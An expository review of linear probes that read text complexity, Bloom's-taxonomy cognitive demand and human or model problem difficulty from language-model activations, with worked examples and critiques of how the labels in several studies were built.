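# Linear probes for input complexity and difficulty in language models

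## What a linear probe measures and what difficulty means

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train only the probe and leave the language model unchanged. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes probing as a prominent way to analyse neural networks for language and reviews its methodological limits. Earlier studies probed for fairly definite properties, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the state of a board game, but from 2025 on several groups turned to the vaguer properties of text complexity and problem difficulty.

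Researchers are interested in probing for difficulty partly because long chains of reasoning cost money. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which questions need them before a model writes anything. Researchers also want to know whether anything inside a language model corresponds to a problem being hard. Probes provide less direct evidence of this than a high score suggests, and what they show depends heavily on whose difficulty the labels record.

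### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which transforms each vector separately. In another example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, a linear map and a normalising step turn each token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

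The layers add to the vector and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have put out. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, write the step from layer l to the next, slightly simplified, as

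x(l+1) = x(l) + Attn(x(l)) + MLP(x(l)).

An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they studied, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a 15-token question produces about two million numbers. A probe usually uses the 4,096 numbers from one token at one layer.

Researchers usually probe the last token in the prompt. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the vector at the third token cannot reflect anything in the tenth. Raimondi and Gabbrielli probe the final token because it alone has attended to the whole prompt. In chat models, the software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to close the user's turn and open the model's. All of these tokens come after the complete question, so Lugoloobi and colleagues try each one at each layer and keep the combination that does best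 on validation data. They report that their probes are sensitive to this choice.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

y = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w holds one weight for each of its dimensions, b is a constant, and y is the predicted score. (Lugoloobi and colleagues leave b out.) When the label is a score, researchers mostly fit the weights by ridge regression. This method picks the w and b that make the following sum as small as possible over n training texts:

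(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − (w·xᵢ + b))² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The left-hand term is the average squared error. The right-hand term penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise in the training data. λ sets the strength of this penalty. When the label is one of two classes, such as "solved" and "not solved", logistic regression passes the same weighted sum z through 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to get a probability. With more than two classes, it computes one weighted sum per class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

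An invented case with two-dimensional activations shows the mechanics. Suppose a rater has scored four texts for complexity.

| Text | Activation (x₁, x₂) | Rated complexity | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery rhyme | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weather report | (−1, 1) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Legal notice | (1, −1) | 6 | 5.5 |
| Physics abstract | (1, 1) | 7 | 7.5 |

With no penalty, the best fit is w = (2, 1) and b = 4.5. For the legal notice, this gives a predicted score of 2·1 + 1·(−1) + 4.5 = 5.5. The predicted score rises fastest along the direction (2, 1). Moving along (1, −2), which is perpendicular to it, doesn't change the prediction, so this probe can't detect anything the model stores along that direction.

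The later studies report four measures, which can disagree. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical size of an error in the units of the score, here 0.5 points. Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and labels follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, and is 0.98 here. Spearman correlation compares only the rank order, and is 1 because the probe puts the four texts in the right order. Setting λ to 2 halves both weights, so the predictions become 3, 4, 5 and 6. RMSE rises to 1.22, but both correlations stay the same. Correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether a probe that ranks texts perfectly also squeezes its predictions towards the middle.

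AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to labels with two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose each of the four texts comes with a question, and a language model misses the questions on the weather report and the physics abstract but not the other two. Pairing each missed question with each correctly answered one gives four pairs. If the complexity score is used to predict failure, it ranks three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. The misranked pair includes the legal notice, a complex text whose question was easy.

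All these figures make the probe look better than it is, because it had three adjustable numbers for only four texts and was tested on the same answers it was fitted to. The problem is far worse in real cases. Raimondi and Gabbrielli train on 940 questions at a time with up to 4,096 weights per class, and a linear model with more weights than examples can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones. Only performance on new inputs counts, so "linearly decodable" means that a linear probe can predict the property on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

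Researchers therefore usually split the data three ways. They fit the probe's weights on the training set and use the validation set to make every other choice, such as the layer, the token and λ. They use the test set only at the end, because if they picked the best of 32 layers by test score, that score would partly reflect luck. For a collection of competition mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues use 640 questions for training, 160 for validation and 2,975 for a single final test. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead. Raimondi and Gabbrielli, for example, split their 1,128 questions into six parts and test on each in turn after training on the other five. A good held-out score still doesn't show how much the probe learned by itself rather than read from the model's representations, so some studies add control tasks with random labels.

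### Four quantities that share a name

Papers in this area write of "complexity" and "difficulty" fairly freely, and the labels behind those words come from four quite different places.

Rated complexity is a rater's judgement of the text itself. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to score 1,024-token passages from 0 to 10 with a rubric that includes vocabulary, syntax, conceptual density and how specialised the subject is. A passage on particle physics scored 9.1, and a set of discussion questions about a novel scored 5.2. The passages come with no task, so there is no success or failure to measure.

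Cognitive demand is the kind of thinking a question requires. Raimondi and Gabbrielli take their labels from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education with six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Reciting the date of a historical event is at the lowest level, and analysing its social and political causes is well above that. The levels classify tasks by type of thinking, not by how many people fail them.

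Human difficulty is how hard people find a problem. The share of test-takers who get it wrong is a crude measure, because that share depends on who sat the test: a 40% failure rate among olympiad contestants means something different from 40% in an ordinary classroom. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people together, from the whole table of right and wrong answers. The reasoning, as *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) puts it, is that only able examinees solve the hard problems, while a broad range of examinees solve the easy ones. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

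P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One unit of extra ability raises it to 73%, and two units to 88%.

The examinees in that formula need not be human. *Easy2Hard-Bench* is a collection of six datasets with difficulty scores. The scores for its competition mathematics, programming and chess problems come from people's results, while those for its grade-school mathematics, science and commonsense questions come from the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. "IRT difficulty" in a paper may therefore refer to difficulty for people or for models, and a reader has to check which dataset the paper used.

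Model difficulty is how often a particular model fails a problem under a particular way of generating answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues use the success rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are correct, and several pass-or-fail measures. Greedy decoding produces a single answer without randomness. Maj@K samples K answers and checks the most frequent one, while Pass@K counts the problem as solved if any of the K answers is correct. These measures can give different results for the same model and question. If a model answers 12, 12, 7, 12 and 9 and the correct answer is 7, the success rate is 0.2, the majority vote fails, and Pass@5 counts the problem as solved.

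These labels also contain sampling noise, which no probe can predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from the smaller models but only 5 from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, to save computation. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 0.07 with 50 samples and 0.22 with 5.

A task can rank high on one of the four quantities and low on another. A long legal notice scores high for complexity, but a question about its date is trivial for nearly everyone. Fermat's last theorem can be stated in one plain sentence, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it. Naming the thirteenth president of the United States requires only recall, the lowest of Bloom's levels, yet many people cannot do it. Most teenagers can give a reasonable answer about whether school uniforms are a good idea, although this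 requires evaluation, which is near the top of Bloom's scheme.

The gap between what people and models find difficult is the best measured. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, four sets of exam questions with known human difficulty. They counted a question as easy for the models if more than 90% of them answered it correctly. By that measure, the models found 70.4% of the hardest third of questions for medical students on the US medical licensing exam easy, and 32.2% of the hardest third for students on SAT mathematics. The researchers also fitted a Rasch model with the language models as examinees, and the resulting difficulties had a Spearman correlation with human difficulty of 0.13 for the medical exam and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. The opposite mismatch was rare, since most models failed at most 1.3% of the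 questions that people found easiest on any exam.

Part of that low correlation is a ceiling effect. Nearly every model answered three quarters of the medical questions correctly, which left little variation to correlate. The two kinds of difficulty are still related. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models that take a test in place of people can preserve much of the human ordering of its questions by difficulty, but how much varies widely with the subject and the test. A probe that predicts human difficulty well may therefore be poor at predicting where the model will fail. The choice of label also affects what a probe can recover. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) found in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* that difficulty labels from people were far easier to decode than labels derived from models' results.

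### Why a linear readout might be enough

A weighted sum is very simple compared with a deep, nonlinear network, so a linear probe could easily have failed. The usual explanation for its success is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses the classic example that the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". If difficulty is stored this way, the step from an easy algebra problem to a hard one should be roughly parallel to the step from an easy geometry problem to a hard one.

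Yang and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a probe trained in one context makes fewer errors in another when the steps in the two contexts are closer to parallel. They add that the steps are seldom perfectly parallel in trained networks. A difficulty probe trained on algebra is therefore likely to make more errors on geometry, even if the hypothesis is broadly right.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that people often conflate. The first, linear representation, is that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present: x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … The second, linear accessibility, is more demanding because it also requires every feature to have a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·x comes close to zᵢ. If k features are active at once, the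 number of dimensions has to grow roughly with k² for linear probes to read them all, but only roughly with k for a nonlinear decoder.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) tries to explain why linear readouts work as often as they do. Transformers pass information along through linear maps, including the final map to token scores. If a linear map must give the same output for every context in which a feature has the same value, the activations in those contexts can differ only in directions that the map sends to zero, like (1, −2) in the example above. The paper argues that the information about the feature therefore lies in a fixed subspace, whatever the context.

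To test the idea, they trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same internal states reached about 20%. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, a pattern familiar from networks with linear outputs, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. Networks evidently don't always develop linear structure, and the kind of readout they train with affects whether they do.

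The theorem assumes that a linear map inside the model can read the feature, and derives the subspace from that assumption. If a model passes an estimate of difficulty from one layer to another through such a map, the estimate should take a linear form. The theorem doesn't show whether any model does this; that has to be tested empirically.

### Decoded, represented, used

A paper that reports a successful difficulty probe may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

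The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the label. A good score on held-out questions shows this, provided the probe beats simple alternatives such as counting words. That is enough for some uses, such as sending hard questions to a more expensive model, where the predictions need to stay accurate on future questions but it doesn't matter what produces them.

A stronger claim is that the model represents difficulty itself, not just something correlated with it. Suppose the hard problems in a dataset are mostly number theory and the easy ones mostly arithmetic. A direction that represents number theory will then predict difficulty very well, on test questions as well as training questions, because both come from the same skewed dataset. In Garg and colleagues' equations, the probe's output is a sum over every feature present in the text, each weighted by the overlap between its vector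 and the probe's. Ridge regression favors overlap with any feature that helps lower the error on the training data, including topic. Evidence that the model represents difficulty therefore has to come from tests that break the link between topic and difficulty, for instance with easy number theory and hard arithmetic, or with new datasets where the two are correlated differently.

A further claim is that the model uses the information when it produces an answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a property may be readable from the activations without the model relying on it for its predictions, so decoding cannot settle this claim. Testing it requires intervention. Researchers remove the direction from the activations, or add to it (steering), and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.

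The best direction for reading a property is not necessarily the right one for changing it through an intervention. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and steering vectors are stored in the same form but behave differently when the coordinates change. If the scale of the first coordinate is doubled in the example with four texts, the probe's weights must change from (2, 1) to (1, 1) to give the same predictions, while a shift of the activations by (2, 1) becomes a shift by (4, 1). The weights and the shift no longer point in the same direction, although the activations contain the same information. If a steering experiment adds the probe's weights to the activations and finds no effect, it may have pushed them in the wrong direction.

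A visible effect is also ambiguous. If the probe's direction represents number theory rather than difficulty, shifting activations along it could well change the model's answers, because the answer depends on the topic. That change would be evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents difficulty.

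## Probing for the rated complexity of a text

Since about 2018, researchers have trained probes to recover simple properties of sentences, such as the number of words and the depth of the syntax tree. A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on, and its depth is the number of links from the main verb to the word furthest from it. More recently, *LARFT* (2026) trains models to write to a requested length and uses probes to check what the models have learned. Probes can read the length of the text so far from the shallow layers, but they can barely read the length of an answer the model has yet to write until around layer 10. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines probes that recover how far apart two words are in the syntax tree. Their accuracy depends mostly on how many words separate the two in the sentence and how deep they are in the tree, and less on how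 predictable the words are.

Anyone can check labels like these by counting or by drawing the tree, but a rater has to score complexity. A probe that predicts those scores captures complexity only to the extent that the scores measure it.

### The AdaptiveK scores

For *AdaptiveK*, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score the complexity of 260,000 passages from 0 to 10. The passages came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, academic papers, books and code. For each of eight models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, they fitted a ridge regression probe to predict the score from the activation at the passage's last token, using 250,000 passages for training and 10,000 for testing. They used the predictions to decide how many features should be active for each passage in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of active features.

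On Pythia-70M, the smallest model, the predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.76 and a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with the scores, and an RMSE of 1.41 points. The Pearson correlation and RMSE imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so always guessing the average would give an RMSE of about 2. The linear probe's RMSE is roughly 30% lower. Nonlinear probes did about as well.

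The larger models give smaller errors. The Pythia figure below comes from the test set and the others from cross-validation on the training passages.

| Model | Parameters | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 1.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1.26 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 billion | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 1.27 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 1.19 |
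| Qwen-3-14B | 14 billion | 1.24 |

Prediction improves from Pythia-70M to the larger models, but there is no clear trend with size among the larger ones. Yao and colleagues conclude more broadly that prediction improves with model size, but Gemma-2-2B does better than Gemma-2-9B, and Qwen-3-8B does better than Qwen-3-14B. Some of these differences may come from the choice of layer, since the probes use selected layers of each model.

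In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the Pearson correlation is 0.766 at layer 4, peaks at 0.814 at layer 22 (RMSE 1.18) and is 0.801 at layer 24. If these figures use all 10,000 test passages, the standard error is only about 0.003, so both the rise and the dip are probably real. Yao and colleagues take the curve as a sign that deeper layers capture complexity progressively better, but the variance explained rises only from 59% to 66%. The last token's embedding contains nothing about the rest of the passage, so the first four layers must already have gathered most of the information that a probe on any later layer can use. This would make sense if the scores depended largely on vocabulary and subject, but the curve alone can't show that they do.

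Most test passages fall within 1.96 RMSEs of the predicted score, which Yao and colleagues also count as evidence for a linear encoding. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a worse probe has a larger RMSE and so a wider interval. If the errors are roughly normal, about 95% of passages will fall inside the interval for any probe, even one that always guesses the average.

The published examples also show predictions being pulled towards the middle of the scale, which a correlation doesn't measure. A text with a score of 1.2 gets a prediction of 3.18, although the passage on particle physics, with a score of 9.1, gets 9.19. Least-squares predictions are pulled in this way whenever the correlation is well below 1. Anyone using the probe to pick out very simple texts would have to correct for this.

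### What the rubric measures

GPT-4.1-mini scored each passage on six dimensions and combined the scores using fixed weights. The last two columns below show invented scores for a technical drug leaflet and a page from a nineteenth-century novel.

| Dimension | Weight | Some of the criteria | Leaflet | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical complexity | 20% | rare words, long words, technical terms | 9 | 7 |
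| Syntactic complexity | 20% | sentence length, subordinate clauses, passives | 3 | 10 |
| Conceptual density | 25% | number and abstractness of ideas | 8 | 6 |
| Domain specificity | 15% | specialist vocabulary, assumed knowledge | 10 | 4 |
| Logical structure | 10% | conditional reasoning, length of arguments | 5 | 7 |
| Contextual dependencies | 10% | allusions, cultural knowledge, things left unsaid | 6 | 8 |
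| **Total** | | | **7.0** | **7.0** |

Both texts score 7.0, although one has short sentences full of specialist terms and the other has long, winding sentences about ordinary life. A probe trained on the total learns to predict the same score for both, so a good result doesn't show which dimension it picks up. The dimensions also overlap. Technical terms count towards both lexical complexity and domain specificity, and assumed knowledge counts towards both domain specificity and contextual dependencies, so a specialised subject raises the total through several dimensions. Yao and colleagues probe only the total, but GPT-4.1-mini also returned a score for each of the six dimensions, so separate probes could show which one the activations predict best.

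Some of the criteria have exact definitions, such as the share of words outside the 5,000 most common. But the prompt has GPT-4.1-mini return only the scores, without any working, so the scores are the model's estimates rather than measurements. The model also computes the final weighted sum itself.

Yao and colleagues don't compare the scores with human ratings or with readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as sentence length and syllables per word. The closest evidence is in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, where Grossman and Chen (2026) had open-weight models rate the readability of texts in 14 datasets. On CLEAR, a set of 1,890 English passages of about 200 words each, a model with a plain prompt reached a correlation of 0.725 with human ratings, compared with 0.517 for the best formula. Averaged over all 14 datasets,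 the two were nearly equal, at 0.595 for the model and 0.599 for the formula. That average includes five languages besides English, and it mixes correlations with accuracies because the task in three of the datasets is to pick the easier of two texts. On the five English datasets with ratings, the averages are 0.72 for the model and 0.59 for the formula.

A language model's ratings are therefore reasonable but far from perfect stand-ins for human ratings of English text. Grossman and Chen tested neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the AdaptiveK rubric. The best Gemma-2-2B probe has a correlation of 0.81 with GPT-4.1-mini's scores on that rubric. If those scores also had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings, the probe's correlation with human ratings could be anything from 0.18 to 0.99, depending on whether the probe reproduces the part of the scores that people agree with or the part that they don't.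 If the probe's errors were unrelated to GPT-4.1-mini's, the correlation would be about 0.59. Only a direct comparison between the probe and human ratings can narrow the range.

Human ratings would not fully settle how complex a text is either, because readability depends on what the reader already knows as well as on vocabulary, syntax and coherence (*Assessing Readability with LLMs*, 2026). A cardiologist, for example, may find a cardiology abstract easy to read. The AdaptiveK rubric addresses this by including how familiar the concepts would be to general readers, so the score assumes one typical reader.

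Khovansky and Mukhanov (2026), in *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T*, try to separate the complexity of a text's meaning from that of its wording. They define semantic complexity as the length per token of the shortest description that would specify the text's meaning. They concede that there is hardly any ground truth for this, so they compare texts that most people would agree differ in complexity, such as sentences from technical Wikipedia articles and sentences from stories for young children. When the two sets have matching word lengths, their measure, which is based on a model's attention patterns, ranks 78.5% of pairs correctly, 12.7 percentage points more than the best alternative. Without the matching, readability formulas do better. So in ordinary text, complex meaning and long words tend to occur together, and a probe might predict AdaptiveK scores fairly well by tracking the wording.

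Even purely syntactic measures can be misleading. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) follows a language model through ten rounds of training on its own output. In the model's text, average syntax tree depth rose by 45.5% and average word length by 25.3%, so the text looked more complex by the usual measures. But the model had lengthened its sentences by chaining phrases with conjunctions rather than nesting clauses, a difference that a rater who goes by sentence length would miss.

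### Complexity partway through a text

Yao and colleagues trained the probe only on the last token of each passage, using scores that describe whole passages, but they also apply it to earlier tokens. For Gemma-2-9B, they report how many features the autoencoder gets at six positions. This number is the predicted complexity passed through a fixed S-shaped curve running from 20 to 320 features, so it can be converted back into an approximate score. The bottom row shows the converted scores, calculated with the paper's default settings.

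| Tokens read | 10 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features allotted | 267 | 282 | 285 | 285 | 286 | 290 |
| Implied complexity score | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |

The paper gives one figure per position, presumably an average, and doesn't report how many texts it covers. Yao and colleagues use the table to argue that their method also works on single tokens. The table does show that the typical prediction stays fairly steady, changing by about one point between the tenth token and the thousandth.

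A steady average prediction doesn't show that the probe can tell a complex text from a simple one after ten tokens. If two texts have scores of 4 and 8, the average prediction is 6 whether the probe predicts 4 and 8, 6 and 6, or 8 and 4. A probe that couldn't distinguish texts after ten tokens could predict the same middling score for all of them, and its average would look just as steady. To tell these cases apart, the paper would need to report the correlation between predictions and scores at each position, or at least the spread of the predictions. It would also need to define the correct prediction after ten tokens, because those tokens may be much more or less complex than the whole passage.

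The figures in the table are also oddly high. Across the test set, the average allocation for Gemma-2-2B is 214 features, which corresponds to a score of about 6, and the highest is 291. The texts behind the table may have been unusually complex, or the Gemma-2-9B probe may run high. The slow rise could also mostly reflect text length rather than complexity. *LARFT* found that shallow layers encode the length of the text so far, and a probe trained only on passages of one length can't learn to ignore it.

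### Reading times as labels

With eye-tracking, researchers can get labels from people without asking them for a judgement. Readers tend to look longer at words that take more effort to process. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) trained linear regressions on a language model's activations for each word to predict how long people looked at it. Their data come from two collections and cover English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. One collection contains the eye movements of 84 native English speakers. For most of the work they used mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers.

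The main alternative predictor was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a word based on the text before it. A probability of one in two gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and one in eight gives 3 bits. In English, activations from early layers predicted first fixations and gaze duration (the time before the eyes first leave the word) better than surprisal did. Surprisal was better at predicting total reading time, which includes rereading, even though it is a single number and the activations have 2,048 dimensions. In the other four languages, surprisal and similar single-number measures were often as good as the activations or better.

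These labels measure the effort of processing one word in context, so they don't directly measure the complexity of a passage. They do suggest a useful baseline for *AdaptiveK*, the passage's average surprisal, which can be computed from the same model without further training. If average surprisal predicted the rubric scores as well as the probe does, the activations would add little information beyond what is already in the model's output.

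Human labels of complexity may depend on who is reading. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) calculates surprisal at every layer of a model and finds that the relationship between layer and reading behaviour changes with the reader's proficiency. A probe for fluent readers' effort might therefore do worse for learners, and the best layer to probe might differ between the two groups. *Activations as Features* (2025) applies probes to a judgement of the writing itself, the essay score, and aims to grade essays on assignments the probe hasn't seen.

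### Levels of Bloom's taxonomy

For cognitive demand, the probe predicts a category instead of a score. Raimondi and Gabbrielli used 1,128 questions, 188 at each of Bloom's six levels, and trained a separate logistic regression at every layer of four models. The probes reached about 90% accuracy on held-out questions early in the network, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

| Model | Number of layers | First layer with at least 90% accuracy |
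|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 4 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 34 | 11 |

Raimondi and Gabbrielli call this point the "cognitive separability onset" and conclude that models organise prompts by cognitive demand early on. They chose the 90% threshold for convenience. With 1,128 questions, the standard error at that accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points, so when accuracy rises slowly across layers, the exact layer at which it reaches the threshold is partly due to chance. The DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of a Llama model, so its agreement with Llama is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

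For most levels, the probes' wrong answers were about one level away from the right one. If the errors were spread evenly over the five wrong levels, the average distance would be 2.3 and only a third would be on a neighbouring level. Raimondi and Gabbrielli take the short distances as a sign that the activations reflect the order of the taxonomy. However, the probes often confuse Apply with Create, which are three levels apart. The researchers suggest this is because both kinds of question tend to be phrased as instructions.

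As a check that doesn't rely on a probe, they averaged the activations for each level and measured the distance between the averages of neighbouring levels. This distance grows with depth. But every layer adds to the residual stream, and the vectors usually get longer in later layers, which would increase the distance between almost any two groups of texts. Ruling this out would require dividing the distances by the typical vector length at each layer.

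The origin of the questions is a bigger problem. Raimondi and Gabbrielli merged two datasets and kept their existing labels. *EduQG* (Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, a collection of multiple-choice questions from textbooks. It has Bloom labels for 903 questions: 660 at Remember, 114 at Understand, 110 at Apply, 19 at Analyse and none at Evaluate or Create. *Dataset of computer science course queries from students* (Zaman, Islam and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which contains 8,811 questions asked by 126 computer science students in Bangladesh.

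All 376 questions at the top two levels must therefore come from the students. At Analyse, at least 169 of the 188 must come from them if each textbook question appears once, or at least 150 if both of its *EduQG* phrasings appear. The lower levels can include any number of textbook questions, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't report the mix. Source and level are confounded, so a probe can predict the level from anything that distinguishes a polished exam question from a student's query.

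This can't explain the whole result. A probe that detected only the source could predict at most two of the six levels, one for each source, and would score no more than 33%. But the source could contribute to the orderly pattern of mistakes. If most Remember questions come from textbooks and every Create question comes from a student, a probe can often tell the two apart by source, so the absence of such errors is weak evidence about the taxonomy.

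The way the data were split may also have helped. Hadifar and colleagues kept whole textbook chapters together when they made their own test set, so that closely related questions wouldn't end up in both the training and test sets. Raimondi and Gabbrielli balanced their six parts by level and don't mention keeping chapters together. If both phrasings of a question are in the data, one may have been used to train the probe and the other to test it.

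The labels for the student questions are the most serious difficulty. Zaman and colleagues compiled a list of keywords for each level, and a program, rather than a teacher, labelled each question by searching it for those words. A student who asks what a program's "compare" function returns wants a simple fact, but if "compare" is on the list for Analyse, the question earns points for analysis. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context. This method produced every label at Evaluate and Create, so at those levels a probe that detects the right keywords is correct by definition.

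The scoring scheme gives a keyword 10 points at Remember, 20 at Understand, 20 at Apply, 25 at Analyse, 35 at Evaluate and 40 at Create, and a question collects points for each level it matches. A question can therefore score 40 from one Create keyword, or from one Understand keyword and one Apply keyword. Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't explain how they turned these totals into six levels. If they assigned levels by total score, some Apply questions would be labelled Create, which could explain some of the confusion between the two.

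Keywords could also explain the early decoding. Two layers are few for working out what kind of thinking a question requires, but they may be enough to carry a word like "justify" to the last token. Raimondi and Gabbrielli recognise this risk and compare their probes with classifiers that use only the text of the question. These classifiers easily beat chance but do worse than the probes.

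## Probing for how hard people find a problem

Contest results are more reliable difficulty labels than a rater's scores because people attempted the problems. Lugoloobi and Russell probed 60 open-weight models for such labels. Their best probe's ranking of competition mathematics problems had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty. Labels based on language models' results were much harder to decode, so Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. The high correlation is well supported, but the conclusion is less so because the two kinds of labels cover different problems.

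### Where the labels come from

The problems and labels come from three datasets in *Easy2Hard-Bench*. Each dataset has its own difficulty scale from 0 to 1, so a 0.5 in one doesn't mean the same as a 0.5 in another.

The AMC set contains 3,975 problems from American school competitions, from the AMC 8 up to the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). One problem, with a difficulty of 0.13, is to find how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes. Another, with a difficulty of 0.78, is to find the largest possible number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table where each row and column has at most four distinct integers.

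For each problem, the researchers took the percentage of contestants who solved it and fitted an IRT model that adds guessing to the Rasch model:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 for a question with five options. If 60% of contestants get such a question right, the formula sets its difficulty β equal to their ability θ. The plain Rasch model doesn't account for guessing, so lucky guesses would make the question seem easier and lower its β by 0.4 units. The researchers then removed the answer options from the problems, so language models see a slightly different task than the students did.

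Percentages alone are not enough to compare problems from different contests unless the contests share problems or contestants. If every HMMT contestant were one unit more able and every HMMT problem one unit harder, the predicted percentages would stay the same. To put the contests on a common scale, the researchers used the contest ratings on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, as a reference. The AMC labels therefore seem to rest partly on expert opinion about which contests are harder.

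The Codeforces set has 7,663 programming problems from online contests. Contestants improve over the years, so the researchers used Glicko-2, a rating system from chess that tracks changes in ability. It treats each attempt as a game between the contestant and the problem, and the contestant wins by solving it. The predicted chance of a win is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(θ − β)))

This is the Rasch formula with an added factor g, between 0 and 1, that pulls the prediction towards 50% when the opponent's rating is uncertain. After each round of games, a problem's rating rises if fewer contestants solved it than predicted and falls if more did.

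No public record shows how people do on the 1,319 grade-school word problems in GSM8K, so the researchers estimated difficulty from language models' leaderboard results. They also ran a survey in which students saw pairs of problems and picked the harder one, without having to solve either. They then searched the leaderboard for a subset of models whose results best matched the students' choices. The resulting labels agreed with the students on 94% of the pairs, excluding pairs that were too close to call. This figure probably overstates the agreement, because the researchers appear to have used the same survey to choose the models and to check the labels. The labels are also a biased measure of how hard the problems are for language models, since the researchers selected those models for agreeing with people.

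### The probes and their scores

Lugoloobi and Russell drew 500 questions at random from each dataset. For every model, they tried each layer with each of the tokens that follow the user's text, scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation and kept the best combination. The table shows the highest score on each dataset. All three scores come from probes on the last token in models with 80 layers.

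| Dataset | Source of labels | Model | Spearman | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | contestants | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 38 |
| Codeforces | contestants | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.81 | 42 |
| GSM8K | language models | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.58 | 35 |

Lugoloobi and Russell say the best place to probe is the middle layers and the last token. That fits the Llama models in the table, but the next two on AMC are Qwen models whose best layers are 61 and 74 out of 80. The best token also varies. On Codeforces, it is the last token for half of the models and one of the last five for the rest. On the two mathematics datasets, it can be as far back as the sixteenth from the end.

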